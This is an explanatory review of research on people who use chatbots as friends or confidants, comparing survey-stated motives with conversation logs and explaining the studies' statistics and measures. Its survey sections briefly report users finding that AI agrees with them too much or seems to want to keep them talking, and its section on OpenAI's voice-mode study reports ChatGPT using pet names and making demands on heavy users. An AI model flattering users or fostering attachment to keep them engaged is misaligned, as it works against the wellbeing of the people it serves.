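# What stated user motives reveal and conceal about harms from relational chatbots

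## Relational chatbots and the ways their effects are measured

A relational chatbot is one that somebody uses as a social partner, such as a friend or confidant. Early conversational programs such as ELIZA worked from scripts, and their limits showed quickly. The large language models behind today's chatbots can keep up an open-ended conversation for months and adapt it to what the user has told them. Many people now talk to these chatbots about their day, their worries and their marriages.

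In the survey reported in *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), it is easy to find people who give entertainment as their reason for using a chatbot and then describe it as a friend. A hypothetical example is a user of Character.AI, a platform where people chat with characters that they or other users have written. He tells a researcher "I use it for fun," and every night he talks to the same character, a ship's doctor who asks after his sister. His answer may be true and still leave out most of what matters about the habit. This raises the questions of what his answer is evidence of and how much weight a company should give it when deciding how the character should behave.

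### Companion apps and general-purpose assistants

Some companies sell chatbots for companionship. Users of Replika, the best-known example, can name their companion and choose whether it is a friend or a romantic partner. Other companies sell assistants, which people also befriend. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Companionship*, studied heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika and found that some confided in ChatGPT and others used Replika as a writing assistant. *Measuring Machine Companionship* (2025) counts both kinds of product as AI companions, along with the bots inside social media platforms.

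*A Life of Its Own* (2026) defines a companion by its relational purpose and the settings that serve it, since companions and assistants increasingly run on the same technology. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) instead defines companion chatbots by capability, covering systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across several interactions. The law exempts bots that people use *only* for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. On a plain reading, it covers a general-purpose assistant that remembers its users and chats about their feelings.

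Estimates of how common relational use is depend heavily on how surveys define it. The Elon University Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) classifies 27% of American adult internet users as AI companion users, based on a May 2026 poll. The category includes anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes. One of these was amusement, so a person who asked ChatGPT for a few limericks would be included. The Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports much lower figures from a February survey, in which 10% of American adults said they ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% said they do so for companionship.

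The two polls' results are closer than they seem. In the full results of *The Rise of AI Companions*, Rainie and Husser (2026) report that 20% of the companion users had turned to AI when lonely and 32% had discussed their feelings with it. Since companion users were 27% of internet users, those shares come to roughly 5% and 9% of all internet users, close to Pew's numbers. This happens mostly in general-purpose products. In the past six months, 83% of the companion users had used ChatGPT and 8% had used Character.AI. In Britain, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* that 33% of about 2,000 adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, again mostly through general-purpose products.

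### From motive to harm

The man's motive for talking to his ship's doctor is easy to confuse with his stated motive or his preferences. His motive is what moves him to open the app, and his stated motive is the reason he gives when asked. A preference is a choice he would make between options, such as a warm reply over a curt one. A woman who opens ChatGPT because she cannot sleep has a motive but may have no preference about what answers her.

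Engagement is how much and how often a person uses a chatbot, whatever the reason or the result. Someone can prefer Replika to every rival and open it twice a year. Satisfaction is the user's own verdict on the conversations, and a student may spend two hours a night on Character.AI and close it irritated every time. (Psychologists divide the territory further, into liking an experience and wanting to have it again.)

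Wellbeing is how well a person's life is going, which researchers in this field measure with questionnaires on mood, life satisfaction, loneliness and social ties. A user can enjoy every chat while growing more miserable over several months. Emotional dependence means needing the chatbot for comfort and feeling distress when it is unavailable. A contented person with many friends may chat every evening without being dependent, and not be upset when the service goes down.

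Ordinary speech often blurs dependence and harm, but *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them. It defines emotional reliance as turning to an AI for emotional support, which it does not treat as a problem in itself. Reliance becomes overreliance when it is compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the person's autonomy. Relational harm is the resulting damage to the user's state of mind, a particular relationship or the user's wider social life. A man may feel wretched whenever his chatbot is offline and still keep his friends, his sleep and his job. Harm can also occur without dependence, as when a first-time user follows a chatbot's bad advice about a quarrel and loses a friend.

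A threshold for overreliance is hard to set when people use chatbots for comfort. Nguyen and colleagues point out that when people use AI to make decisions, researchers can say that someone relied on it too much if they accepted a wrong output, but comfort can't be wrong in that way. A threshold by quantity would require someone to decide how much comfort from a machine is too much, so researchers look for qualities such as compulsion instead.

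### Surveys, logs and studies over time

A survey is the most direct way to learn a stated motive or a mood, and it can reach thousands of people, but the answers depend on how the questions are asked. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year. In the first round, participants chose one primary reason for use from companionship, productivity, entertainment and curiosity, so someone who came for both entertainment and companionship could report only one. Their answers suggested that people often combined these uses, so in the second round participants rated each use separately. Even with well-designed questions, surveys still rely on users' own accounts of conversations that nobody else has seen.

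Conversation logs show the topics, tone, length and frequency of chats. In the 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, 237 of the 1,131 participants donated their chat histories, which contained 464,687 messages. That was too many to read by hand, so the team used a language model to sort them, and its mistakes carry over into the results. The donors were also volunteers, who may differ from people who keep their chats private.

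Role-play makes transcripts harder to interpret, because a declaration of love may come from the user or from a character the user is playing. Nguyen and colleagues set aside 41 of their 155 donated transcripts because they consisted solely of storytelling. Logs also end when the app closes, so they don't record whether the user then called a friend or lay awake.

Studies that follow the same people over time can show whether chatbot use or loneliness came first, something a single measurement can't establish. For example, they can test whether heavy users grow lonelier than other people who started out equally lonely. Such studies are still scarce. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating*, a scoping review of research on problematic AI use, found mostly cross-sectional designs, which question people only once.

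Some studies combine methods so that each makes up for weaknesses in the others. The 2025 Character.AI study compared a survey answer, a free-text description and chat logs from the same users. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) paired an analysis of ChatGPT's own usage data with a controlled trial. Separate studies may also share data. The two Character.AI studies have five authors in common and baseline samples of similar size (1,131 and 1,182), so they probably draw on many of the same people and should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

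### Why random assignment matters

Suppose that people who talk to chatbots a lot are lonelier than people who do not. The chatbot may have made them lonelier, loneliness may have led them to the chatbot, or something else, such as a long illness or a move to a new city, may have left them both lonely and with more free time to use one. The correlation alone cannot show which explanation is right. Following people over time weakens the second explanation but does little about the third, because statistical adjustment only accounts for factors the researchers measured.

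Random assignment deals with all of these differences between users at once. Kirk and colleagues built versions of one language model that differed in how relationship-seeking they were, meaning how far they acted as if they wanted a personal bond, for example by claiming feelings or showing interest in the user's life. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk to one version over four weeks. With groups of that size, people who are lonely, ill or have just moved house should be spread about evenly across the versions, as should people with traits that no researcher has thought of. If the groups then differ by more than chance would produce, the version they talked to is the likely cause.

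Random assignment supports causal claims only about the conditions that were assigned. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on the same trial as Phang and colleagues. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversation. Participants had to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day, but the researchers did not otherwise assign how long they used it. Comparisons between text and voice are therefore causal evidence, but comparisons between heavy and light users are correlational. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so an overall change in loneliness over the month could be due to the holidays or the season.

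Trials have a further weakness for studying motive. Participants in this one earned $100 for completing it and talked to ChatGPT because the researchers had asked them to. An experiment that gives people a reason to use a chatbot can reveal little about the motives of someone who already has his own, like the man with the ship's doctor.

### Reading the statistics

Studies in this field report many of their results as standardised coefficients, written β. The formula is β = *b* × (*s*ₓ / *s*ᵧ), where *b* is the raw change in an outcome for each unit of a predictor, and *s*ₓ and *s*ᵧ are the standard deviations of the predictor and the outcome. A standard deviation is, roughly, the typical distance of scores from their average. Standardising means the result doesn't depend on whether a questionnaire runs from 1 to 4 or from 0 to 100. In the year-long study, interaction intensity (a survey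 score for how far chatbot use is part of a person's daily life) at the start predicted interaction intensity at follow-up with β = 0.43. If two participants matched on everything else in the model, the one who started a standard deviation higher ended on average 0.43 standard deviations higher. When the predictor is a yes-or-no answer, such as whether someone picked companionship, the coefficient usually gives the gap between the two groups in standard deviations of the outcome.

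Any such number comes from a sample, and a confidence interval shows how far sampling error might have moved it. The 95% interval around that 0.43 runs from 0.31 to 0.54. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. If an interval includes zero, the link could be positive or negative. The estimated link between companionship use at baseline and later self-disclosure (how much people share about themselves) was 0.19, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.46, which is compatible with a sizeable link or with none.

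A percentage-point difference is one percentage subtracted from another. Pew's 10% for emotional support is 6 percentage points above its 4% for companionship, and two and a half times as large. Kirk and colleagues use the abbreviation "pp" more loosely, for points on a rating scale from 0 to 100. An effect of 6pp in their trial means that the average rating was 6 points higher, not that 6% more people felt something.

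An indirect, or mediated, association runs through a middle step. In the usual example, displacement, chatbot use takes the place of time with other people, and less time with people goes with lower wellbeing. Researchers estimate the size of an indirect association by multiplying the coefficients for its steps. Zhang and colleagues found a coefficient of −0.17 between interaction intensity and time spent with others in person, and one of about 0.14 between time in person and wellbeing. The product is about −0.02, or one fiftieth of a standard deviation. Researchers choose the order of the steps, and multiplying the coefficients does not test that order. Zhang and colleagues measured all three quantities in the same follow-up survey, so the results could have been much the same if people felt low for other reasons and withdrew from company.

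Finally, many participants drop out of these studies. Of the 1,182 users who began the year-long study, 439 answered the second survey, a loss of 63%. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, 2,539 people enrolled and 981 finished, partly because the rules excluded anyone who skipped three days in a row. Kirk and colleagues kept 89% of the people in their four-week trial. Large losses matter most when the people who leave differ from those who stay. The remaining sample will look too healthy if the users who fared worst stopped responding, and not healthy enough if the contented ones lost interest. People can also stay in a study after quitting the chatbot, as did 108 of the 439 who answered the second survey, who had given up Character.AI in the meantime.

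### The main questionnaires

Fang and colleagues used one questionnaire for each of four outcomes.

| Outcome | Questionnaire | Answers | Sample item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | UCLA Loneliness Scale, short form (ULS-8) | 1 (never) to 4 (often) | "I feel isolated from others." |
| Social ties | Lubben Social Network Scale (LSNS-6) | 0 (none) to 5 (nine or more) | How many friends the person could call on for help (paraphrased) |
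| Emotional dependence | Craving items from the Affective Dependence Scale (ADS-9) | 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree) | "Honestly, I always need the chatbot to be available." |
| Problematic use | Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale (PCUS) | 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree) | "I have attempted to reduce my chatbot usage but without success." |

Loneliness and social ties need separate scales because the number of friends a person has does not determine whether they feel lonely. The researchers adapted the dependence items from questions about other people, replacing the partner with "the chatbot". Some of these items fit ChatGPT poorly, such as one about the emptiness a person feels when the chatbot "distances itself".

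The scale for problematic use covers plain signs of trouble, such as lost sleep, but it also includes items on spending more and more time with the chatbot and on turning to it to relieve anxiety. A person who often uses a chatbot for comfort will therefore score somewhat higher even if nothing has gone wrong, and some of the correlation between heavy use and "problematic" use comes from the wording. The review *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* counts at least seven instruments for measuring such use, each supported by only a few studies, so a high score in one study may not mean the same thing as a high score in another.

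Both Character.AI studies measure overall wellbeing with the Comprehensive Inventory of Thriving. The 2025 study used six of its items, on life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, social support and belonging. Because half of these concern other people, a thin social life is partly linked to low "wellbeing" by the design of the measure. A cheerful user who is content to be alone will score lower than he might expect.

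## What people say when asked why they use chatbots

When researchers ask people why they use chatbots, they usually say they do it for fun, out of curiosity or to get things done. Fewer say they want company. This is true of adults, teenagers and even people who open a companion app every week. But the share who mention company can double when the question changes, so the percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how the question was worded.

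### Surveys of adults and teenagers

In May 2026, the Elon University Imagining the Digital Future Center asked 80 questions of 1,000 American adults it had already classed as companion users. One question, "Which ways have you used AI in the past 6 months?", let people choose any number of eleven answers. The most common were research (72%) and entertainment (66%). Fewer people chose personal advice (38%), role-play (17%) or romantic chat (9%). These answers describe what people used AI for but not quite why, since someone might look up a medical symptom out of boredom.

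Entertainment was a poor predictor of how much someone used a chatbot. People who used one only a few times a year chose it as a reason more often (76%) than daily users did (66%). Only 4% of these occasional users chose discussing feelings, compared with 44% of daily users. The occasional group had only about 80 people, but a 40-point gap is too large to be explained by the small sample.

Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, surveyed 404 more committed users, all adults who had used a companion chatbot at least weekly for a month or more. They asked why participants had started and why they continued, with a list of reasons and room to elaborate for each question. Curiosity about the technology made up 31% of the answers for starting, entertainment 26% and companionship 12%. For continuing, the figures were 21%, 24% and 10%.

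Liu and colleagues describe the 12% as a share of participants, but the exact figure, 12.24%, would be about 49.5 of the 404 people. The percentages are more likely shares of all the boxes people ticked, which would also explain why the five reasons listed for starting to use chatbots add up to about 95% rather than more than 100%. If participants ticked two boxes each on average, about a quarter of them ticked companionship. The answers are also old for this technology, since the team posted a first version of the paper in October 2024.

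Teenagers answer much as adults do. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) reports on a survey for Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media for families. According to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025), the survey covered 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025 and defined AI companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". ChatGPT counted if a teenager used it that way. Growthyweb's *72% of U.S. Teens Have Talked to AI Companions, New Study Shows* (2025) lists the main reasons as fun (30%), curiosity about the technology (28%), advice (18%) and the fact that the companion is always there (17%). The last reason is hard to interpret because a teenager who gives it names a feature of the product without saying what need it meets. In the same survey, 33% said they used companions more like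 friends, which the answer "fun" would not reveal.

A newer survey, Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), reached 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. It covered all kinds of AI, including image generators and search summaries. Interviewers asked the 1,032 children who used AI "How often do you use AI for…?" about each of seven purposes, with answers from almost constantly to never, but didn't ask for their reasons. Of these children, 89% used AI for fun and 85% for schoolwork, while 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, including 13% who did so at least once a week.

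When all the children in the same survey chose whom they would talk to first about their feelings, 56% picked a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot. Since 86% of the children used AI, the 37% of users who had talked to it about their feelings make up about 32% of the whole sample, roughly six times the share who would choose a chatbot first. The two answers are compatible, because a girl can prefer to talk to her mother and still ask ChatGPT at midnight, when her mother is asleep. The "first choice" question alone would not have captured that use.

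### Anthropic's interviews

Interviews give people more chance to explain themselves than tick-box surveys do. In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by Claude. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on 80,508 of these interviews, in 70 languages. The main question was "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" Claude then sorted each person's answer into a single category. The most common was better work, with 19%, followed by personal transformation, with 14%, which included companionship, self-understanding, therapy and fitness. About a fifth of the people in the personal transformation category wanted mental health support and 5% wanted romantic connection, or about 3% and under 1% of all interviewees.

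The interviewer could also ask about the reason behind an answer, and this often changed it. Many people first mentioned productivity, but when Claude asked what being more productive would make possible, they talked about time with their families. One office worker in Colombia said that being more efficient had let them cook with their mother the previous Tuesday instead of finishing tasks. A survey would have recorded this person's motive as work. It is hard to say which motive is the real one, and there may be no single answer, because people do one thing for the sake of another and the reason they give depends on how far the interviewer pursues the question.

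The interviewees were active users who had found Claude worth continuing to use and had agreed to talk to an AI about AI, so their answers are a bad guide to how common any wish is among the public. The interviews are more useful for their detail and for showing which hopes and fears occur together in one person.

### Uses and gratifications theory

Researchers who ask people why they use chatbots assume that people can give a useful answer. In media research, this assumption is part of uses and gratifications theory, which holds that people choose media to meet needs they can name. A gratification is the satisfaction they get, such as information, entertainment, company, a firmer sense of who they are or a better mood. *Interpersonalized Affordances* (Eom and Renner, 2026) takes the theory's core from a 1973 paper by Katz, Blumler and Gurevitch. In this account, audiences pursue goals, driven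 by identifiable needs, and media compete with other ways of meeting those needs. The theory also holds that people can explain their choices and that researchers should withhold judgment of those choices while they listen.

To apply the theory to AI companions, Eom and Renner recruited 20 adults in November 2025 from Reddit forums for people with such companions. The participants had used their companions for between four months and five years. The interviews, which averaged 44 minutes, covered what had first drawn people to the chatbot, what they had hoped for, what they got and how this had changed. The researchers then compared the answers with the theory's usual list of gratifications and added to the list when answers didn't fit it.

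Most of what the participants described was already on the list. They used the chatbot to calm down, speak freely, feel heard and have their sense of themselves confirmed. One participant sometimes woke at night unable to tell an asthma attack from an anxiety attack. Friends and the therapist were out of reach at that hour, and a doctor would only have sent the participant to the emergency room. The theory explains this case well because it compares the chatbot with the alternatives available at the time, so the chatbot did not have to be better than a friend to be useful. Another participant, who was recently divorced, missed deeper conversation despite dealing with more than a hundred people a day at work, and would have seemed well connected by a count of social contacts.

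The list did not fully capture how a chatbot satisfies people. Unlike a television programme, which can provide company but is the same for every viewer, a chatbot responds to each person and remembers what that person has told it. One participant's chatbot had stored memories of somebody who had died, and the participant felt known and took comfort in not being the only one to hold those memories. Eom and Renner call such features "interpersonalized affordances", meaning technical capacities that please users because users see them as qualities of a partner.

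The standard criticism of the theory is that it takes people's accounts at face value. If a woman says she talks to her chatbot to calm down, the researcher records mood management as her gratification without checking whether she is calmer afterwards, whether she would have calmed down anyway, or whether anxiety is really what makes her open the app. She may not know why she opens it, or may prefer not to say. The theory is also hard to refute, because a researcher can find a need to fit almost any habit, for example by classifying an hour of irritable scrolling as "passing the time".

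Eom and Renner accept much of this. They write that recollections like these cannot establish whether companions improve wellbeing or produce dependency. Their recruitment matters too, because one of the forums was r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, whose members were unlikely to say they used AI mainly for practical tasks. But withholding judgement is useful, because a researcher who arrived with a theory of addiction might have interpreted the night-time asthma story as a craving and never asked whether anyone else was awake.

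### How the form of the question changes the answer

The Elon University Imagining the Digital Future Center asked 1,000 people about friendship and loneliness several times in one questionnaire, and their answers changed considerably.

| Subject | Wording | Form | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendship | AI has become "somewhat like a friend or confidante to me" | Choose one of three descriptions | 17% |
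| Friendship | "Do you consider AI to be a friend?" | Yes, no, or more complicated than that | 31% yes |
| Friendship | "I think of my interactions with AI as a kind of friendship" | Agree or disagree | 42% agreed |
| Loneliness | Used AI when lonely in the past six months | Tick all that apply | 20% |
| Loneliness | Ever uses AI when "feeling lonely or depressed" | Tick all that apply | 23% |
| Loneliness | "I sometimes chat with AI just to feel less alone" | Agree or disagree | 38% agreed |

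In the first row, 38% of the sample chose the comfortable middle description, that AI is mostly a tool but good for the occasional friendly conversation. Many of those people could later agree, without contradicting themselves, that their chats were "a kind of friendship". Agreeing with a mild statement also commits a person to less than choosing a label does. But the table can't isolate the effect of format, because the questions also differ in content, and some cover six months while others have no time limit. To isolate it, a pollster would have to randomly assign people to different versions of one question.

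The man with the ship's doctor could produce such different results if four researchers questioned him in the same week and he answered them all honestly.

Suppose a user enjoys a chatbot's sea stories. If a researcher asks for only one main reason he uses it, he truthfully picks entertainment, and the researcher records him as someone who doesn't come for company.

If a survey lets people tick every reason that applies, a man might tick both entertainment and companionship. He then counts as a companionship user, and so does a woman who ticked companionship because of one bad night.

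Rating each reason from 1 to 5 shows a difference between the two users. He rates entertainment 5, companionship 4, curiosity 2 and productivity 1, while she rates companionship 2. Of the three question formats, this one captures the most detail. But people may use the scale differently, so his 4 may mean the same as someone else's 3, and people who tire of a long grid tend to give every remaining item the same rating.

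When the question is open-ended, he writes that he talks to a ship's doctor before bed and that the doctor asks after his sister. None of the other answers mention his sister, and that detail may matter most. But he hasn't given a reason for using the chatbot, so someone has to classify his answer as companionship or role-play and record it in the results as though he had chosen that category himself.

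Asking users for their "one main reason" is the worst way for a business to learn how many of them come for companionship at all. The year-long Character.AI study dropped this question after its first round. The question makes sense when the aim is to learn what people would miss most.

Researchers can create the same effect after the interview through how they classify the answers. Anthropic asked people "Has AI ever taken a step towards that vision for you?" and had Claude give each answer one label. Emotional support was the label for 6% of answers. When Claude instead looked for emotional support anywhere in the same interviews, it found that 16% of people had mentioned it as a benefit and 13% had experienced it.

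Survey results can also be distorted when respondents interpret a term loosely. Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) reports that 35% of 1,000 American adults surveyed in May had used such an app at least once, compared with Pew's 4% for companionship. Some of the gap comes from counting people who tried an app once, but many of Verasight's respondents presumably counted ChatGPT as a companion app too.

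### Missing people, fear of judgement and worry

People describe their circumstances more reliably than they explain their behaviour. A woman may be wrong about why she opens ChatGPT at night but still know that she has nobody to phone.

Two polls link using chatbots for companionship to having few close relationships or trouble making friends, which users may not mention when asked for a reason. In the Elon University poll, 29% of respondents with two or fewer close relationships had used AI when lonely, compared with 15% of those with six or more. In the first group, 23% would rather have a conversation with AI than with friends or family, compared with 4% in the second. Common Sense Media found that among children who used AI, 48% of those who found it hard to make friends had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, compared with 31% of those who found it easy. Neither survey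 can show whether the chatbot use came first.

Some people who turn to chatbots lack someone to talk to for only a few hours. One of Anthropic's interviewees, in Argentina, described being awake at three in the morning, with a wife who was asleep and a psychologist who was unavailable. A bereaved woman said she had had no friends or family to confide in since her mother died. Both would count as users of emotional support, but that category doesn't show whether a user has anyone else to turn to.

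Fear of judgement comes up almost as often as loneliness. In the Elon poll, 39% said they told AI things they would not tell other people. Some were ashamed, some wanted to spare their families worry, and others feared what a listener might do. One person with bipolar disorder, quoted in the report by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, discussed suicide with a chatbot but not with a therapist, for fear of being forced into hospital. Another valued AI as a place to vent suicidal feelings "without fear of judgment or action" and added that there was no relationship in it. Someone like that could sincerely choose "just a tool" in a survey, and a company that took the answer as a sign of low risk would be wrong.

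Users also report worries about their chatbot use. In the Elon poll, 35% said that AI sometimes seemed to agree with them too much, and 27% that it seemed to want to keep them talking. One in five had asked an AI whether their own use of AI was healthy, though its answer may not be impartial.

Anthropic reports that people who valued emotional support were three times as likely to fear becoming dependent on it. In its interviews, 16% of people named emotional support as a benefit, 12% named dependence as a harm, and 22% raised at least one of the two. About 6% must therefore have raised both (16 + 12 − 22 = 6). Most people who valued support did not mention dependence, but a little over a third did, about three times the 12% rate among everyone interviewed.

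The order of the questions may have inflated the overlap. Claude asked first for hopes and then for developments that would run against them, which encourages people to name a downside of whatever they have just praised. Anthropic argues that this would have affected all five of the hope-and-fear pairs it studied about equally, whereas the ratios ranged from 1.6 to 3.0. But the ratios would have differed anyway, because half of the interviewees mentioned saving time, and the ratio for a subject that common cannot exceed 2. The link between support and dependence is probably real, but the estimate of its exact size is not very reliable.

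About 7% of the interviewees feared future dependence, while 5% had already seen dependence in themselves or someone else. A graduate student had begun telling Claude things they could not tell their partner, and compared it to an emotional affair. A user in South Korea confided in Claude when a friendship came under strain, and lost the friend.

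## What people say compared with what their conversations contain

Researchers can check what users report against conversation logs. On Character.AI, companionship is far more common in the logs than among users' stated motives. On Claude and ChatGPT, emotional conversations are such a small share of the total that some commentators think few people have them. Both results depend on how researchers label the conversations and whether they count messages, conversations or people.

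### How researchers label conversations

Researchers who use a language model to sort conversations write a yes-or-no question, such as whether the user is seeking emotional support, and explain what should count as a yes. The model labels each conversation, or part of one, and the researchers count the labels.

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, OpenAI's study with the MIT Media Lab, Phang and colleagues printed the full text of the questions a model answered about users' conversations. Five broad questions ask whether a conversation shows loneliness, vulnerability, self-doubt, dependence or problematic use. Twenty narrower questions ask about particular signs, twelve in the user's messages, six in ChatGPT's and two in the exchange between them. To save computing time, the model answers a narrow question only if it has answered yes to a related broad one.

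This shortcut probably misses some contented users. Suppose a woman chats to ChatGPT every evening about her allotment and calls it her best mate. If the model detects no sign of loneliness, dependence or the rest, the question about affectionate language is skipped, and the researchers record that she used none.

The wording of the questions matters here as much as it does in a survey. The question on affectionate language covers anything "affectionate or appreciative", and one of its examples is "Thank you for being here." A polite user could trigger that label without feeling any affection.

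In the Character.AI study, Zhang and colleagues checked the model by having three people review a sample of 50 of its labels for users' descriptions of their chatbots. The reviewers agreed with the model 92% of the time. They also agreed well with one another, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.87, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the chat logs, reviewers judged whether the model's summaries and labels were accurate, and agreed with 97% of the summaries and 93% of the labels. That is an easier test than labelling the chats from scratch, because people tend to accept a plausible answer already in front of them.

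Small error rates add up in long conversations. In the trial that accompanied OpenAI's platform study, Phang and colleagues gave a conversation a label if the model flagged any of its messages. If a model wrongly flags one message in 100, a conversation of five messages has about a 5% chance of a false alarm, but one of 100 messages has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Heavy users tend to have longer conversations, so they would look more emotional than light users even if they weren't.

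The team tested a correction for this. It works out how likely it is that *K* messages, drawn at random from the conversation, would include a flagged one. If the conversation has *N* messages and the model flagged *m* of them, the score is

1 − C(*N* − *m*, *K*) / C(*N*, *K*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With *K* set at 10, a single flagged message out of 100 gives the conversation a score of 0.1 instead of 1. The correction lowered the scores of the heaviest users somewhat, but the overall pattern stayed the same. In the platform study the model read each conversation in one go, so errors should not pile up in quite the same way, though a long conversation still gives the model more to find.

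### Messages, conversations and people

In a hypothetical group of 100 people, each person has 100 conversations with a chatbot. For 30 of them, 10 of those conversations are relational, and the other 70 people have none. Relational conversations then make up 300 of 10,000, or 3%, although 30% of the people have had them.

When everyone talks equally often, the share of conversations of this kind equals the share of people who ever have them, multiplied by the share of those people's conversations they make up. Here that gives 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03. The same 3% could come from three people who use the chatbot for nothing else, or from all 100 people having three such conversations each. A company might worry much more about the first case, but it could not tell the two apart by counting conversations.

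Some people use chatbots more often than others, so the busiest users dominate a count of conversations. A programmer who opens 1,000 conversations a month counts as much as 100 people who open ten each. Counting messages instead gives a different result, because relational conversations can run long. If 97 practical conversations have four messages each and three relational ones have 100 each, relational talk is 3% of conversations and 44% of messages.

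In 2025 Anthropic looked for "affective" conversations in a random sample of about 4.5 million Claude conversations from its free and Pro plans. It defined these as personal exchanges that people enter out of an emotional or psychological need, such as for coaching, counselling, companionship or romantic role-play. They made up 2.9% of the sampled conversations, and companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%, according to ForkLog's *The Overstated Popularity of AI Emotional Support*.

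The data can't support the conclusion about popularity in ForkLog's title. The figure would be 2.9% if one user in 34 talked to Claude only about feelings, or if more than half of users did so in one conversation out of twenty. And 2.9% of the sample is still about 129,000 conversations.

Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) quotes Anthropic's observation that long coaching or counselling conversations occasionally turn into companionship. If each conversation gets only one label, some of that companionship will be counted as coaching.

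Chatterji and colleagues (2025) counted ChatGPT messages and found that 1.9% were about relationships and personal reflection and 0.4% were for games and role-play, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. At 2.5 billion messages a day, 1.9% is more than 47 million. These figures are consistent with Pew's finding that 10% of American adults ever use chatbots for emotional support, because a tenth of adults could easily send a fiftieth of the messages.

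The same data yield a much larger share under a different label. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* classes 11% of usage as "expressing", which covers messages that neither ask for information nor get a task done and usually involve personal reflection, exploration or play. A man's complaint to ChatGPT about his boss would count as expressing, even though someone sorting messages by topic might not file it under relationships.

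Newer figures are higher, partly because they use broader definitions. A more recent Anthropic analysis of one million Claude conversations found that about 6%, or 60,000, sought personal advice, such as whether to take a job or leave a partner. University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice. Is that prudent?* equates this with tens of thousands of people, but one person may account for many of the conversations. Relationships were the subject of 12% of the advice conversations, or about 0.7% of the whole sample. Most of the rest concerned health, careers and money. Asking Claude for advice about a relationship is also quite different from treating Claude as a partner.

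*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) classifies the turns in its chat logs by the role users give the chatbot instead of by topic. Participants treated ChatGPT as an adviser in 47.6% of turns, an assistant in 38.1% and a companion in 14.2%. Audio accounted for 86.3% of the companion turns, so an analysis of typed messages alone would have missed most of them.

### OpenAI's study of voice users

OpenAI's platform study did track individual people, but they were an unusual group. It focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. On each day of the study, Phang and colleagues selected the 1,000 people who had sent the most voice messages and followed them from then on. They compared these heavy users with a random sample of other voice users. The model attached about 36 million labels to just over 3 million conversations. These labels are apparently the "nearly 40 million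 ChatGPT interactions" mentioned in OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

In November 2024, 4,076 heavy and ordinary users responded to a pop-up survey of eleven multiple-choice questions on the ChatGPT website. The two groups gave similar answers. Only a minority of each considered ChatGPT a friend, though heavy users were slightly more likely to. Ordinary users reported enjoying casual conversation with ChatGPT slightly more than heavy users did.

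The groups' conversations differed more than their survey answers did. Every label appeared more often for heavy users, and some appeared more than twice as often. The three labels that Phang and colleagues name as examples of this doubling all describe ChatGPT's behaviour: using a pet name, expressing a desire and making demands on the user. The difference therefore doesn't necessarily mean that heavy users were hiding an attachment or hadn't noticed it, since a user can truthfully say that ChatGPT isn't a friend even if it calls them "honey". Many of the people in the logs also never took the survey, which appeared only on the website, whereas voice mode was at first available only on phones.

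The team could compare each person's survey answers with their conversations for about 400 heavy users, who had answered the survey and held more than 80% of their conversations in English. The table shows how often four of the labels appeared, grouped by users' responses to the statement "I consider ChatGPT to be a friend".

| Label | Strongly disagreed | Neither agreed nor disagreed | Strongly agreed |
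|---|---|---|---|
| User's language is affectionate or appreciative | 15.0% | 20.3% | 26.6% |
| User seeks emotional support | 10.8% | 16.6% | 21.4% |
| ChatGPT asks personal questions or shows marked interest in the user | 26.6% | 37.2% | 45.3% |
| ChatGPT uses a pet name | 0.8% | 2.7% | 11.2% |

People's survey answers were related to how they talked, but did not reliably show whether a given conversation was affectionate. Those who firmly called ChatGPT a friend used affectionate language in just over a quarter of their conversations. That was nearly twice the rate among those who firmly denied it, who used such language in about one conversation in seven.

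Pet names rise most steeply. Some users may have asked ChatGPT for them, and others may have grown fonder of it after it used a few. The data can't separate these explanations, and each percentage is also rather uncertain because the 400 people are spread over five possible answers.

The study also suggests that emotional talk is concentrated among a small share of users rather than spread evenly. Most heavy users rarely triggered most of the labels, often in less than 1% of their conversations. In the top tenth of users the labels appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. An average across the platform would mostly hide this heavy use.

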